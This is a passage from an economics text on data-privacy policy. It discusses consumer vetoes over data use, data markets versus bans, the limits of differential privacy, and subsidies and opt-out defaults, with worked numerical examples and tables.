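Consent could cover how firms use data as well as who provides them. Sun proposes giving each customer the right to veto the use of another person's record in setting her price. Ben could still share his data and a firm could use them to set his price, but if Ann objected, the firm could not use them to set hers. Acemoglu and colleagues briefly suggest something similar for advertisements and other services.

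In Sun's insurance example, disclosure about one customer can only hurt similar people who would otherwise pay the low price of 1, so they veto it. Similar people who would otherwise pay 3 can only gain, so they allow it. Both choices are also best for society, because higher prices prevent some worthwhile purchases and lower prices allow more of them.

The effects on total surplus, compared with no disclosure, are as follows for the retailer's customer and two people loosely related to him:

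| Rule | The retailer's customer | Person who would have paid 1 | Person who would have paid 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free use | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Veto | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The veto removes only the harm, whereas a ban also removes the benefits and free use leaves the harm in place. The regulator does not need to know who gains and who loses for the veto to work.

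The veto becomes more important if the retailer can sell its data to the insurer. In Sun's model, the right to sell changes only how the two firms divide their profits until enough other people's prices depend on the data. The retailer then switches from revealing half of its big spenders to revealing everything. If it can capture all of the insurer's extra profit, it switches when, for each customer whose data it sells, there are at least four people like the one who would have paid 1. Without a veto, the switch raises each of these people's average loss from 0.188 to 0.375.

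To decide whether to use a veto, customers need to know the price they would otherwise get, and few do. They also choose before they know how much they will value the policy. If they already knew, the insurer could infer something from a veto, as it can from a refusal to share. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a pricing algorithm trained on millions of records does not use Ben's record separately when it calculates Ann's price. A workable veto would probably have to be a single choice about whether the firm may use other people's data for her at all. A veto also cannot protect Ann from a shop that raises its list price because many people share, since the shop uses no prediction about her.

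### Free sale, a ban or a market

Much of the policy debate concerns whether a shop may sell its customers' records to advertisers, lenders and other firms. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) compares three rules. Under *data anarchy*, a shop cannot credibly promise to keep a record private, so everyone who buys the product also gives up her data. Under a ban, the shop cannot sell any records. In a *data market*, the law enforces the shop's promises, so it can offer a private version of the product and a cheaper one that lets it sell the buyer's data.

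A ban prevents the privacy loss but can raise the price of the product, because the shop no longer earns money from the data. Whether buyers gain overall depends on what Dworczak and colleagues call the *privacy beta*. It is positive if people who value the product more also lose more from the use of their data, and negative if they lose less.

Suppose one buyer values a product at 0.5 and another values it at 1. Without data sales, the shop charges 0.5. With data sales, the first buyer loses 0.1 in privacy, so the shop has to lower the price to 0.4 to keep her. The second buyer also pays 0.1 less. If the second buyer's privacy loss is 0.2, her surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If it is 0.05, her surplus rises to 0.55. Data sales therefore hurt her when she loses more privacy than the first buyer (positive beta) and help her when she loses less (negative beta).

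The rules also change who buys the product at all. Taking both effects into account, Dworczak and colleagues find:

| Privacy beta | Data market compared with anarchy | Data market compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Positive but small | Nobody is worse off | People who value the product less prefer the market, others prefer the ban |
| Negative | People who value the product less prefer the market, others prefer anarchy | Nobody is worse off |

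They also give tests based on prices. When the beta is positive, the data market leaves nobody worse off than a ban if and only if the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. When the beta is negative, the market leaves nobody worse off than anarchy if and only if its cheapest version costs no more than the cheapest version under anarchy. A regulator would still need to estimate the beta and predict prices under a rule not yet in force.

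Dworczak and colleagues conclude that a data market is an imperfect but robust compromise. However, a consumer in their model loses privacy only if a firm buys her own record. The model includes the effect of data sales on product prices, but not what the sold records reveal about people who chose the private version. If buyers' data were correlated, some could pay extra for privacy and still lose much of it because others chose the cheaper version. A data market would then compare less favourably with a ban, which would protect these buyers.

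### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy, the standard mentioned earlier, requires that for any set of possible results,

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, including her record can make any result at most about 11% more likely.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a result, but not what the result reveals about people in general. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that a customer in some town values its policy at 3 rather than 1, so it charges 1. It then surveys 1,000 people in the town and finds that 40% value the policy at 3. One answer changes this percentage by at most 0.1 points, so the insurer can achieve an ε of 0.1 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The noisy result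 will almost certainly still be above one third, so the insurer will raise its price to 3 for everyone in the town. A person who values the policy at 3 but refused to take part loses 2, even though the survey was differentially private.

Differential privacy also protects a group less than it protects one person. If *k* people withdraw together, the bound becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the bound for all 1,000 people is e^100, which is too large to guarantee anything. Marginal and average value differ here too, because each record has little effect on the price that all the records together determine.

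Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, in *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?*, design a different method for masking and shuffling data. It reveals as little as possible about each user's own data for any given amount of information it reveals about a parameter common to all users. This is useful if the common parameter is harmless, but the method doesn't prevent harm that comes from revealing the parameter itself, such as the average willingness to pay in a town.

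Such guarantees may even increase a harmful spillover. They reduce the harm to each person from sharing their own data, so more people may agree to share, and a firm will then learn the common pattern more accurately. In an earlier example, the noise that the data intermediary added similarly made a harmful sale profitable. Differential privacy is useful for a medical study whose results help everyone, however, because it can encourage more people to take part.

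### Encouraging beneficial sharing

When too few people share, a subsidy can close the gap between private and social returns. In the example of 1,000 patients, a payment of 0.001 to each made everyone willing to share because they all had the same cost of sharing. If costs differ, a sponsor who cannot tell people apart has to pay everyone enough to persuade the most reluctant person it needs. The extra payments do not themselves reduce total surplus, but the taxes that fund them might.

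A subsidy can also enable a beneficial data sale when the producer would pay less for the data than the intermediary has to pay for it. For the ten consumers with unrelated tastes and a common error, 0.114 per consumer would cover this gap. Each consumer would gain about 0.205 from the sale, so she would be 0.091 better off even if she paid for the subsidy through taxes. But the government would have to know that this market has a common error. If consumers had a common taste and already knew it well, the intermediary would trade without a subsidy, and the sale would be harmful.

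Another option is an *opt-out default*, which includes people's data unless they object. It costs less than paying everyone and can reduce bias. In the earlier example, 20% of a population had a stigmatised illness, but only 11% of the people who opted in had it. Suppose 80% of people with the illness and 95% of everyone else stay in under this default. The illness would appear in about 17% of the records.

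Defaults affect people who have no strong preference and people who have one but do not notice the choice. The participation rate under an opt-out default is therefore a poor measure of how many people are willing to share. Someone with a very high *v* may lose more by staying in than others gain from her record, so opting out has to be easy, and people need to know they can.

The same default would be a mistake for harmful data. When Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 1.5, people already sell too readily, and the default would also share the data of those who did not notice the choice. It would also undermine the outcome in which neither sells because each expects the other to refuse, since each would have reason to think the platform already has the other's data.
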